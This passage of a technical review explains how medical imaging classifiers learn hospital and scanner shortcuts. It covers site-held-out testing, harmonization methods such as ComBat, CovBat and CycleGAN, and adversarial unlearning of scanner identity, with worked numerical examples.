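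E = Σ_f Σ_c (Σ_s m_sc n_sf − N_f / k)²,

subject to Σ_c m_sc = 1 for every site s.

The bracket measures how far fold c is above or below its equal share of class f. The constraint puts each site in exactly one fold.

With only five invented hospitals, we can find the best split into two folds by hand. Each fold should have 50 patients with the mutation and 100 without. Any surplus in one fold leaves an equal shortfall in the other, so E = 2(d₁² + d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are the first fold's surpluses of patients with and without the mutation.

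Hospital A can be placed in the first fold without excluding any distinct split, because the folds are interchangeable. Each of the other four hospitals can join A or not, giving 16 possible assignments. A supplies 40 of the 50 patients needed with the mutation but only 20 of the 100 needed without it, so it should be grouped with hospitals where the mutation is rare. Adding B and D contributes 20 patients with the mutation and 80 without, bringing the fold to 60 and 100, so d₁ = 10, d₂ = 0 and E = 200.

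| First fold | Second fold | First fold, with / without | Second fold, with / without | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | C, E | 60 / 100 | 40 / 100 | 200 |
| A, E | B, C, D | 60 / 80 | 40 / 120 | 1,000 |
| A, B | C, D, E | 50 / 70 | 50 / 130 | 1,800 |
| A | B, C, D, E | 40 / 20 | 60 / 180 | 13,000 |

The first row is the best assignment because it is the only one with an E below 1,000. It is still not perfect, because 38% of the patients in one fold have the mutation, compared with 29% in the other.

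In the real data, the program balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of the 58 features. For seven features, at least one fold had over ten patients too many or too few in some class. All seven were in colorectal cancer, which had fewer sites. For microsatellite instability, one fold contained over three-quarters of the patients, because a single organisation had supplied most of those whose status was known. Dividing that organisation's patients between folds would have fixed the balance but let models benefit from the site shortcut again.

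Keeping sites apart can also hide a real biological association that occurs at only one site. If that site is in the test fold, the classifier cannot learn the association, and if it is in the training data, the classifier can learn the association but won't find it in the test data. The resulting drop in performance looks the same as the loss of a shortcut. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that their method can discard true associations in this way.

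### Holding out a scanner

When the scanner is a better unit than the hospital, a developer can hold out one scanner at a time. Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, provide data for this from 13 CT scanners at eight Swiss centres. They scanned a phantom, a stand-in for a patient, which they had printed on paper with iodine ink from a real person's CT scan. Its liver section has six marked regions: two cysts, two areas of normal tissue, a metastasis and a hemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels).

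The full dataset has 1,378 image series from 649 scans at five radiation doses. For the classification test, Amirian and colleagues used the 268 series at one dose. In leave-one-scanner-out testing, they trained a classifier to identify tissue type using images from one to 12 scanners, tested it on a scanner outside the training set, and repeated this for all 13 scanners. The table gives the accuracy for three sets of image features.

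| Features | Trained on 1 scanner | Trained on 12 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard measurements of brightness, shape and texture | 0.920 | 0.986 |
| Small neural network | 0.949 | 0.998 |
| SwinUNETR, a larger pretrained network | 0.819 | 0.985 |

When the training and test sets both contained scans from all 13 scanners, the SwinUNETR features gave an accuracy of 0.998. Every scanner had imaged the same tissue, so knowing the scanner did not help identify the tissue. The drop to 0.985 must therefore come from the change to an unfamiliar scanner, not from the loss of a shortcut. The drop is small, but the task was easy because every scan contained the same six regions.

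Siemens made six of the 13 scanners, including two Definition Edge and two Definition Flash machines. When one Edge is the test machine, the other can be in the training set. The features clustered strongly by manufacturer, so the test scanner may closely resemble one in the training set. Amirian and colleagues warn that this similarity biases the evaluation. When they train on fewer than 12 scanners, they use independent manufacturers where possible, but training on 12 requires every scanner except the test machine.

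Holding out all of one manufacturer's machines at once would be a harder test. But it would give only four results here, and holding out Siemens would remove nearly half the scanners from training.

### What a handful of sites can show

A large number of images cannot make up for a small number of sites. In the stomach-slide study, which had more than 5,000 slides, the AUC of one version of Vanchhay and colleagues' main model ranged from 0.793 to 0.878 across the five hospitals, with a mean of 0.843. If the hospitals are a random sample with normally distributed AUCs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is roughly 0.80 to 0.89, and the 95% prediction interval for another hospital is about 0.74 to 0.95.

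The way a study combines its sites can also change which model looks better. In Vanchhay and colleagues' study of five hospitals, one hospital supplied 52% of the slides, so it dominated any pooled result. Their main model beat a standard attention-based method by 0.010 when they averaged the hospitals' AUCs, a statistically significant difference, but was 0.002 behind when they pooled all the slides. The average gives each hospital equal weight, so it is more useful to a developer who wants to know how the model will do at a new hospital.

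Good results at every held-out site don't rule out a shortcut that all the sites share. DeGrave and colleagues pointed out the same limit for external tests. If every hospital uses portable machines for its sickest patients, for example, testing at more hospitals would make the result look more convincing without showing whether the model relies on the type of machine.

### Estimating the drop without outside data

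Developers with data from only one source can't hold out a site. For this situation, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose training a second network on scrambled images. They shuffle the pixels within each image at random, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the number of pixels at each brightness level. If a network can still predict the disease, they attribute its success to differences in how the images were made. They then estimate

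external AUC = internal AUC − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5.

The 0.5 is included because a network that learns nothing from shuffled images has an AUC of 0.5, and in that case the internal figure needs no correction.

The tests of the method covered 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and hospital discharge summaries. The table shows some of the results. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are large chest X-ray collections from hospitals in Boston and at Stanford, respectively.

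| Training data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 (CheXpert), 0.76 (NIH) |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.76 (NIH) |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 (CheXpert) |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung-disease CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
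| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

(Rounding explains why some estimates differ by 0.01 from the formula.)

The paper reports that the internal AUC was too high by 0.20 on average and the estimate too low by 0.04. The estimate's errors partly cancelled out because some were too high and others too low. Ignoring direction, the average error across the 11 comparisons works out at about 0.05 for the estimate and 0.17 for the internal AUC. The estimate was therefore much more accurate on average, but not consistently. For networks trained on CheXpert, the internal AUC was closer to the truth, and for heart tracings, the estimate was 0.18 too low.

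The method assumes that brightness levels reveal only how an image was made. Ong Ly and colleagues checked this by testing the shuffled-image networks on shuffled data from elsewhere. The average AUC was 0.52, so very little of what the networks had learned applied to the new data. The AUC was 0.60 for heart tracings, which suggests that some of the information was genuine.

The subtraction also assumes that a network trained on intact images relies on brightness as much as one that has no other cue. If the disease is easy to see, the network may not rely on brightness, and the estimate will be too low. The method can also fail in the other direction. Shuffling destroys any cue that depends on shape or position, so the method could miss a classifier that relied on whether a side marker was round or square. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest other alterations for such cases, such as masking the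 lungs in a pneumonia task, and still recommend testing on data from independent hospitals.

### What journals and regulators ask for

Reporting checklists call for authors to disclose how they split the data, but do not require a particular split. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, includes an item on the level at which the training and test data are separate, such as image, patient or institution. TRIPOD+AI, which covers clinical prediction models, includes an item on whether and how authors examined differences in performance between groups such as hospitals or countries. A study that used a random split can comply with either by saying so. Howard and colleagues go further for collections from several hospitals, recommending that authors report how the outcome varies between sites and, where it does vary, that no site appear in both the training and test data.

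The US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator have published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. As Ong Ly and colleagues summarise them, training and test sets should not overlap, and developers should consider factors related to data acquisition and site.

In January 2025, the FDA gave more detail in draft guidance for companies seeking to market AI-enabled devices. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA asks companies to describe how they collected their data, the size and limitations of each dataset, and how they ensured that results would generalize across patient populations and clinical sites. It also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale, since a change in patients or disease patterns can affect the model.

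The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains nonbinding recommendations and is labeled "Draft – Not for Implementation". For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority lists. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalizing it a top priority for the following 12 months.

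## Can harmonization remove site differences before a model is trained?

Testing at held-out hospitals can expose a shortcut but cannot remove it. Harmonization tries to remove the site differences that make the shortcut possible by correcting measurements taken from the images, features that a network computes from them, or the images themselves. All three kinds of correction usually reduce the site differences considerably but rarely remove them completely, and their effect on diagnosis is often much smaller.

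### Measurements: ComBat

ComBat, one of the most widely used methods for harmonizing measurements, was first developed to correct gene-expression data. *Recalibrating single-study effect sizes using hierarchical Bayesian models* credits Fortin and colleagues, among others, with showing that it also works for brain scans. Their 2018 study of cortical thickness, the depth of the brain's outer layer, compared ComBat with two simpler corrections that only subtract each site's average shift. *Neuroharmony* (Garcia-Dias, Scarpazza and colleagues, 2020) reports that ComBat gave the most robust results of the three.

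Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, write the model for measurement v of person j at site i as

y_ijv = α_v + x_ijᵀβ_v + γ_iv + δ_iv e_ijv.

- α_v is the overall mean.
- x_ijᵀβ_v is the effect of covariates, such as the person's age and sex.
- γ_iv is the additive site effect, which shifts every value at the site up or down.
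- δ_iv is the multiplicative site effect, which widens or narrows the spread of values there.
- e_ijv is the remaining variation between people, including noise.

ComBat estimates these terms, removes the two site effects and puts the rest back:

y*_ijv = (y_ijv − α_v − x_ijᵀβ_v − γ_iv) / δ_iv + α_v + x_ijᵀβ_v.

In an invented example, the average thickness of one brain region is 2.50 mm at age 60 and falls by 0.01 mm a year. Site A shifts measurements by −0.10 mm and multiplies their spread by 0.8, while site B shifts them by +0.10 mm and multiplies their spread by 1.2.

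| Step (mm) | Person at site A, aged 50 | Person at site B, aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured thickness | 2.58 | 2.62 |
| Average for that age | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| Measured minus average | −0.02 | +0.22 |
| After removing the site's shift | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| After dividing by the site's spread factor | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Corrected thickness | 2.70 | 2.50 |

Before the correction, the older person seems to have the thicker cortex. Afterwards, the younger person's cortex is thicker by 0.20 mm, and each person's cortex is 0.10 mm thicker than the average for their age.

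The result depends on including age as a covariate. If people at site A were 50 on average and people at site B were 70, the difference between scanners would exactly cancel the effect of age, and the raw average would be 2.50 mm at both sites. Without age in the model, ComBat would find no shift to correct. A similar problem arises when a disease is more common at one site.

A small site gives poor estimates of its own shift. ComBat steadies them with empirical Bayes, a method that uses the other measurements from the same site as a guide. Let γ̂ be the shift estimated from n scans for one region, m the site's average shift across all regions, τ² the variance of the shifts between regions, and σ² the variance between individual scans. The steadied estimate is

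γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + σ²m) / (nτ² + σ²).

Suppose that γ̂ is 0.30 mm, m is 0.10 mm, τ is 0.1 mm and σ is 0.2 mm. With five scans, ComBat would use a shift of 0.21 mm, well below the raw estimate. With 100 scans, it would use 0.29 mm. It treats the spread factors similarly. Based on Fortin's work, Garcia-Dias and colleagues accepted scanners with as few as five people.

This borrowing makes sense only if a scanner affects the measurements similarly. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024) therefore corrected two types of measurement separately in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*. A "site" in this model can be a single scanner. *Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Hippocampal Atrophy, Not Cortical Thinning*, a study of older adults, treated each scanner as its own site when a centre had several.

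### What CovBat adds

ComBat corrects each measurement's mean and spread but not the correlations between measurements. Suppose two sites measure the thickness of the same region in the left and right halves of the brain. After ComBat, both measurements have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at each site, but their correlation is 0.8 at site A and 0.2 at site B. Someone with a thick left side and a thin right side is then much more likely to come from site B, and a classifier can use that to identify the site.

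CovBat, which Chen and colleagues developed, starts with the values left after applying ComBat and removing the covariate effects. It uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns in which these values vary together. Here the two patterns are the sum of the two sides and their difference, each divided by √2. CovBat adjusts each person's scores on these patterns so that the scores' mean and variance match across sites, then converts the scores back into measurements and restores the covariate effects.

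| | Site A | Site B | Both sites after CovBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sum | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between left and right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Chen and colleagues tested CovBat on 62 thickness measurements from 505 people in the ADNI Alzheimer's project. A classifier identified Siemens scanners with an AUC of 0.89 on the raw data, 0.66 after ComBat and 0.46 after CovBat. The AUC for distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people rose from 0.74 on the raw data to 0.78 after ComBat and 0.79 after CovBat. CovBat's extra step removed much more of the manufacturer signal than ComBat alone but hardly changed how well the Alzheimer's classifier performed.

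CovBat needs enough people to estimate the correlations. In simulations with 25 people per site and at least 48 measurements, it could make the site easier to detect. The ADNI data averaged about eight people at each of 64 sites, which is a reason to treat the 0.46 with some caution.

### Leakage from the test data

If a developer harmonizes the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, the test scans influence the correction, which is a form of data leakage. Marzi and colleagues list many earlier studies that did this. Chen and colleagues also did it in their main analysis, but they report that the results largely held when they fitted CovBat on only part of the data.

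Leakage can make a correction look better than it is. Suppose ComBat sets a site's average to zero across all its scans, but the 80% used for training happen to average +0.02 mm. The remaining 20% must then average −0.08 mm. A classifier that has learned to associate slightly high values with this site will misclassify the site's test scans more often than guessing would.

Marzi and colleagues found in simulations that fitting ComBat on all the data, including the test set, can push a classifier's accuracy at identifying the site below chance. With ten sites of 25 people each, chance is 10%. The classifier's accuracy was 5.4% when they fitted ComBat on all the data and 10.0% when they fitted it on the training set alone. With 250 people per site, accuracy with this leakage was 8.5%, much closer to chance.

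They then used real brain scans from 1,740 healthy people in 36 datasets, each collected with a single scanner and protocol. They measured cortical thickness and fractal dimension, which describes how intricately the cortex folds. The table shows how often a classifier identified the right site from cortical thickness, averaged across sites.

| Ages (number of sites) | Guessing | No correction | ComBat fitted on all scans | ComBat fitted on training scans |
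|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–13 (11) | 9% | 45% | 9% | 13% |
| 11–20 (9) | 11% | 45% | 13% | 15% |
| 18–87 (12) | 8% | 40% | 9% | 9% |
| 5–87 (36) | 3% | 28% | 6% | 7% |

ComBat made the site much harder to identify in all eight analyses, which covered two measurements in each of four age groups. But without leakage, accuracy in identifying the site fell to chance in only one of them, cortical thickness in adults.

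Leakage had less effect on predicting age. Across the full age range, the average error when predicting age from cortical thickness was 7.35 years with leakage and 7.55 without. Leakage made a larger difference in simulations with 36 sites of 25 people, where the error was 7.3 years with leakage but 8.1 on people excluded from the fitting. Marzi and colleagues did not report the error on uncorrected data, so their study does not show whether ComBat improved the prediction.

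The diagnosis can leak too, if a developer includes it as a covariate. Rearranging the ComBat formula gives

y* = (y − γ) / δ + (1 − 1/δ)(α + xᵀβ),

so the corrected value depends on the covariates x unless δ is exactly 1. If a disease thins a region by 0.20 mm and δ is 0.8, a scan labelled "diseased" comes out 0.05 mm thicker than an identical scan labelled "healthy". Chen and colleagues included the diagnosis in this way, so part of the rise from 0.74 to 0.79 could come from the labels. A hospital could not apply the same correction to a new patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

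### Separating equipment from recruitment

ComBat estimates a single shift for each site, which combines the effects of the site's equipment and of the people it recruits. Covariates such as age account for only some of the differences between people. Scanning the same people at every site separates the two causes, because any consistent difference between sites must then come from the equipment, its settings or how staff used it.

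Suppose the cortex measures 0.30 mm thicker on average in healthy volunteers at site B than in those at site A. If people scanned at both sites have a cortex that measures 0.20 mm thicker at B, then 0.20 mm of the gap comes from the equipment and 0.10 mm from recruitment. Unless a covariate explains the 0.10 mm, ComBat will treat the full 0.30 mm as a site effect.

Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, applied this idea to psychiatric research in Japan. Nine healthy men visited 12 sites, for a total of 411 scanning sessions. The measurement of interest was functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. Yamashita and colleagues fitted one model to the travellers' scans and to those of patients and volunteers recruited locally:

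connectivity = average + equipment + recruitment + disorder + individual + noise.

The table shows the typical size of each effect, measured as its standard deviation over 35,778 pairs of regions.

| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | 0.066 |
| Equipment and settings | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Recruitment of healthy volunteers | 0.027 |
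| Recruitment of patients | 0.021–0.022 |

On average, the equipment effect was larger than the effect of any disorder. Phase-encoding direction, a scan setting that affects how the image distorts, contributed most to it, followed by manufacturer, head coil and scanner model. A label for scanner model alone would therefore miss the largest contributor.

Yamashita and colleagues subtracted only the equipment effect, which reduced that effect by 29% and improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 40%. They also found that a model in which each site draws on its own subpopulation fitted the differences in recruitment between sites better than one in which all sites sample a common population. Removing those differences would make the data less representative of patients in general.

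Travelling-subject studies are expensive, and this one relied on nine men aged 24 to 32, so we can't tell from it whether the scanners affect older or diseased brains differently. All the autism patients came from one site, so the autism effect in the table includes any recruitment effect at that site. The correction also covers only the sites that the travellers visited. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* used a travelling-subject correction for the data it searched for markers, but ComBat for the independent data used to check them.

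### Network features: subtracting the hospital's mean

Developers can apply the same kind of correction to neural network features. *Investigation of ComBat Harmonization on Radiomic and Deep Features* found that ComBat reduced the effects of manufacturer and field strength on network features from abdominal MRI. Vanchhay and colleagues used a simpler method in their October 2026 study of stomach slides from five Korean hospitals. They used a foundation model to turn each slide patch into 4,608 numbers, then subtracted the hospital's average for each number, taken over all its patches. This corresponds to ComBat's additive site effect alone, without covariates or empirical Bayes.

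To check how much hospital signal remained, they predicted each slide's hospital from the 15 slides with the most similar features. Accuracy fell from 0.910 to 0.709, while always naming the largest hospital would give 0.52. They also tried two methods that adjust the spread and correlations of the features as well. One of these was whitening, which rescales each hospital's features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. These methods cut the accuracy to 0.587 and 0.570 but did not improve the diagnosis of cancer:

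| Correction | Average AUC at held-out hospitals |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Subtract each slide's own mean | 0.817 |
| Subtract the hospital's mean | 0.827 |
| Whitening for each hospital | 0.825 |
| CORAL, which aligns correlations | 0.814 |

The gain of 0.007 from subtracting the hospital's mean was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same model varied by about as much. The correction raised the AUC at four hospitals and lowered it at the fifth. With other ways of combining the patches, it raised the AUC of two models by 0.008 to 0.009 and did not change that of a third. When Vanchhay and colleagues pooled all the slides instead of averaging the hospitals, no model clearly improved. They call the gains small and inconsistent. Much of the hospital signal in these features seems to have had little influence on the classifier.

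A new hospital's mean can be calculated without diagnoses. In the main analysis, Vanchhay and colleagues calculated it from all the held-out hospital's slides. When they used only ten unlabelled slides, the average AUC changed by less than 0.001. When they used none and instead subtracted the average of the four training hospitals' means, their main model's AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.836. This makes the method easy to introduce at a new hospital, but it also means that using the hospital's own mean barely improved performance in this study.

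### Changing the images

The usual image correction for tissue slides is stain normalization. Simple versions match the average and spread of each colour to those of a reference slide. Others estimate the colours of the two dyes and the amount of each in every pixel, then redraw the slide with the same amounts but the reference slide's dye colours. They calculate the amounts from absorbance, −log₁₀(I/I₀), where I₀ is the light entering the tissue and I the light coming through, because doubling the amount of dye doubles the absorbance. The recolouring leaves sharpness and fine texture largely unchanged, which helps explain why Howard and colleagues could still identify the site afterwards.

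MRI scans have no dyes to separate, so they need a different approach. Applying ComBat to every point of an image works poorly. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* reports that a version of ComBat applied to whole brain scans produced blurred images that had artefacts and showed disrupted brain tissue.

CycleGAN is a deep-learning method that translates images from one site's style to another's without needing scans of the same people at both. One network, G, turns images from site A into images in the style of site B, and another, F, does the reverse. Two further networks learn to tell real images from translated ones, and G and F train to fool them. That alone would allow G to turn every scan into the same convincing picture of a brain from site B. A second requirement, cycle consistency, discourages this by penalizing the difference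 between an image and its round trip:

cycle loss = average |F(G(a)) − a| + average |G(F(b)) − b|.

Roca, Kuchcinski and colleagues (2023), in *A three-dimensional deep learning model for inter-site harmonization of structural MR images*, built a CycleGAN for whole brain scans and tested it on 1,525 healthy adults from six scanners. When they translated all the scans into one scanner's style, the average error of an age predictor trained on data from all six fell from 4.48 to 3.91 years. The test images came from the same datasets used to train the CycleGAN, so leakage may account for part of the gain.

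Another family of methods separates a scan into a code for anatomy and a code for appearance, then combines the anatomy with a different appearance. The hard part is teaching a network to tell the two apart. *Learning multi-site harmonization of magnetic resonance images without traveling human phantoms* (Liu and Yap, 2024) describes CALAMITI, which trains on two types of scan of the same person at the same site. The anatomy is the same in both, so any difference must be appearance. A later method, HACA3 (2023), adds a third code for artefacts such as noise and motion, and can combine several types of scan from the same session.

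Liu and Yap's method, MURD, needs only one type of scan and a site label. It learns one anatomy code shared by all sites and a separate appearance code for each site. They trained it on 20 scans from each of three manufacturers and tested it on 1,000 from each. After harmonization, differences in brain tissue volumes between manufacturers disappeared, while the difference between boys and girls remained. All the scans came from one study of children aged 9 and 10, so the three manufacturers' groups were probably quite similar before harmonization.

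In *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement*, Caldera, Cavinato and Ieva (2026) describe a three-dimensional method that can produce images without any particular scanner's style. During training, the appearance code includes a switch for each scanner and site. Afterwards, they turn all the switches off to produce these images. They trained the method on 655 scans of healthy people and did not adjust it further for the tests below, which avoids the leakage that Marzi and colleagues describe.

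| Task | Original images | After harmonization |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting age, average error | 4.08 years | 2.81 years |
| Detecting Alzheimer's disease, AUC | 0.857 | 0.899 |

These gains are much larger than those for the stomach slides. But Caldera and colleagues split the people at random, not by site, so the results don't show how well an Alzheimer's classifier would work at a hospital outside its training set. On the same Alzheimer's task, an earlier method, IGUANe, left the AUC at 0.857 and slightly lowered the balanced accuracy.

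### A scanner with no estimated correction

ComBat and CovBat need a group of scans from every site. *Site effects how-to and when*, a review of site-correction methods, notes that a fitted CovBat correction applies to new people only if they come from a known site. This is a serious limitation for a hospital that wants to use a finished model on one patient. It also complicates held-out-site testing, because fitting a correction for the test hospital requires some of its data.

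Neuroharmony, by Garcia-Dias and colleagues, predicts the correction from the scan itself. They first ran ComBat on brain volumes from 15,026 healthy people and 62 scanners. They then trained one model for each of 101 brain regions to predict ComBat's correction from 68 measures of image quality, such as noise and contrast, and the person's age, sex and original brain volumes. All of these are available for a single scan, so Neuroharmony can correct a scan from an unknown scanner without other scans from the same machine. It reduced scanner differences on machines not used in training.

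Neuroharmony works only if the new scan's quality measures fall within the range of the training data. Since it learns to copy ComBat, it presumably copies ComBat's mistakes. The training data included only healthy people aged 18 to 70, and illness could affect some of the same quality measures, for example by making a patient move more during the scan. Neuroharmony might then treat a sign of illness as a scanner effect.

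The ten-slide approach of Vanchhay and colleagues is simpler if a hospital can supply a few unlabelled images before using a model. The method of Caldera and colleagues needs no scans from the new site, and their tests included GE, a manufacturer absent from the training data. A CycleGAN like the one built by Roca and colleagues must be retrained for every site.

### Altered anatomy and missing lesions

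A translated image can look realistic and still be wrong. If the people at the target site are older, larger fluid-filled spaces in the brain help identify a real image from that site, so the translating network may learn to enlarge them. Cycle consistency doesn't prevent this, because the return network can learn to shrink them again.

To preserve variation due to age, Roca and colleagues trained their networks on the same mix of ages from both sites. Without this step, the translated images lost a significant part of that variation. They cite an earlier study that found a similar problem with brain tumours. Balancing the training images is a good solution when the developer knows what differs between the sites, but it can't protect against a difference that nobody recorded.

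Several checks suggest that harmonization preserves large structures. A neuroradiologist rated 60 scans before and after harmonization with Roca and colleagues' method, without knowing which version was which. The two sets of ratings showed good to excellent agreement on brain shrinkage, fluid spaces and similar features. Caldera and colleagues scored the structural similarity of pairs of images on a scale where 1 means identical. Original and harmonized scans of the same person scored 0.975, compared with 0.680 for scans of different people. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method is trained partly on the same kind of score. A small error would also barely change a score for the whole image, since a lesion 10 mm across takes up about 0.5 ml of a brain of roughly 1,200 ml.

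Travelling subjects, who are scanned on more than one machine, allow a more direct check, because a translated scan should match the real scan of the same person on the other machine. Roca and colleagues had 75 people scanned on two machines within three months. Translation raised the similarity between the paired scans from 0.952 to 0.953 in one direction and lowered it to 0.950 in the other. The two machines already produced fairly similar images, so translation had little room to improve the match. In Liu and Yap's test with eight travelling subjects, MURD's translated scans matched the real ones better than those from two other methods.

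None of these checks covers lesions, since both Roca's and Liu and Yap's studies used only healthy people. Liu and Yap acknowledge that a brain tumour could interfere with MURD. They propose adding abnormal scans to the training data so that the network learns to treat disease as anatomy, but had not tested this. The better Alzheimer's results of Caldera and colleagues suggest that their method preserves the widespread shrinkage typical of that disease, but a small tumour or patch of damaged tissue is harder to preserve. Until someone tests these methods on scans with known lesions, it would be risky to give a lesion detector only the translated images.

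## How does adversarial unlearning remove scanner identity from a network?

Harmonization corrects the data, whereas adversarial unlearning changes how the network trains. During training, the network has three parts:

- The feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, its features.
- The task predictor uses the features to predict the diagnosis, or whatever else the developer wants to know.
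- The scanner classifier uses the same features to predict which scanner made the image.

The developer trains the scanner classifier to be as accurate as possible, and trains the feature extractor to make that classifier fail while keeping the features useful for the task. The finished model doesn't need the scanner classifier, so unlearning doesn't slow its predictions.

### Reversing the gradient

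A network normally learns by gradient descent. For each weight, the software calculates how quickly the error changes as the weight changes (the gradient), then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the feature extractor and the scanner classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so an update to the feature extractor that would have helped the scanner classifier hinders it instead.

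Let L_y be the task loss and L_d the scanner loss. For a diagnosis, L_y is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis, and L_d is −log of the probability that it gives to the correct scanner. The feature extractor minimizes L_y − λL_d, while the scanner classifier minimizes L_d. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) writes one training step as three updates:

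θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μλ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

Here θ_f, θ_y and θ_d are the weights of the feature extractor, task predictor and scanner classifier, and μ is the step size.

Suppose that raising one weight in the feature extractor would reduce both losses, with gradients of −0.3 for the diagnosis loss and −0.5 for the scanner loss. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, which is ordinary training, the weight rises by 0.03. With λ = 0.1, it rises by 0.025. With λ = 1, it falls by 0.02, because raising it would reduce the scanner loss more than the diagnosis loss.

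### The confusion loss

Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, trained the scanner classifier and the feature extractor in turn, with a different loss for each. (Their "scanners" were sources of everyday photographs.) Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, adapted the method to brain scans. For each batch of images, their training takes three steps:

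1. Update the feature extractor and task predictor to reduce the task loss.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and update the scanner classifier to reduce the scanner loss. This finds the scanner information that remains in the features.
3. Freeze the scanner classifier and update the feature extractor to reduce the confusion loss.

If the scanner classifier gives probability p_k to scanner k out of N, the confusion loss is

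L_conf = −(1/N) Σ_k log p_k.

This loss is smallest when the classifier gives every scanner the same probability. The table shows both losses for an image from scanner A when there are three scanners.

| Probabilities for scanners A, B and C | Scanner loss | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.03 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.08 |

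Before unlearning, the classifier assigns 90% probability to the correct scanner and 5% to each of the other two, which gives a confusion loss of 2.03. When it assigns equal probability to all three, the loss reaches its minimum of log 3, or about 1.10.

The last row shows why the two methods can behave differently. Gradient reversal trains the feature extractor to raise the scanner loss, which is highest when the scanner classifier is confidently wrong. But a classifier that is reliably wrong is still using information about the scanner. When Dinsdale and colleagues tried gradient reversal on two datasets, training became unstable and the scanner classifier ended with 7.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Swapping its answers would have given 92.8%. The confusion loss penalizes this outcome.

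### Brain age from three datasets

Dinsdale and colleagues trained networks to estimate healthy people's ages from brain scans. They used 5,508 training scans from UK Biobank, 813 from the US collection OASIS and 452 from Whitehall II, another British study. Each dataset came from a different Siemens scanner model, and the OASIS scanner had half the field strength of the other two.

Ordinary training on this mixture would mostly fit UK Biobank. They therefore averaged the age loss within each dataset before adding the three together, so that each dataset counted equally. They also trained networks with this loss but without unlearning, to separate the effects of the two. Before unlearning, they trained the scanner classifier until it worked well, because a classifier that never identified the scanner could not show whether unlearning had removed anything. The table gives the average age error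 in years on new scans from the three datasets.

| Training method | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall II | Scanner accuracy (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Per-dataset loss | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Per-dataset loss and unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Unlearning reduced scanner-classification accuracy almost to chance without making the age estimates worse. Most of the improvement on OASIS and Whitehall II came from the per-dataset loss, not from unlearning.

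They also trained networks on two datasets and tested them on the third. Each row shows the error on the dataset left out of training.

| Unseen dataset | Ordinary | Per-dataset loss | Per-dataset loss and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall II | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

The UK Biobank error of 3.38 years is strikingly close to the 3.25 years for a network trained on UK Biobank alone. But the paper prints the same mean and standard deviation (3.38 ± 2.64) for the network trained on all three datasets, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. On the other two datasets, adding unlearning to the per-dataset loss made almost no difference. The evidence that unlearning helped on unseen scanners therefore comes mostly from the UK Biobank figure.

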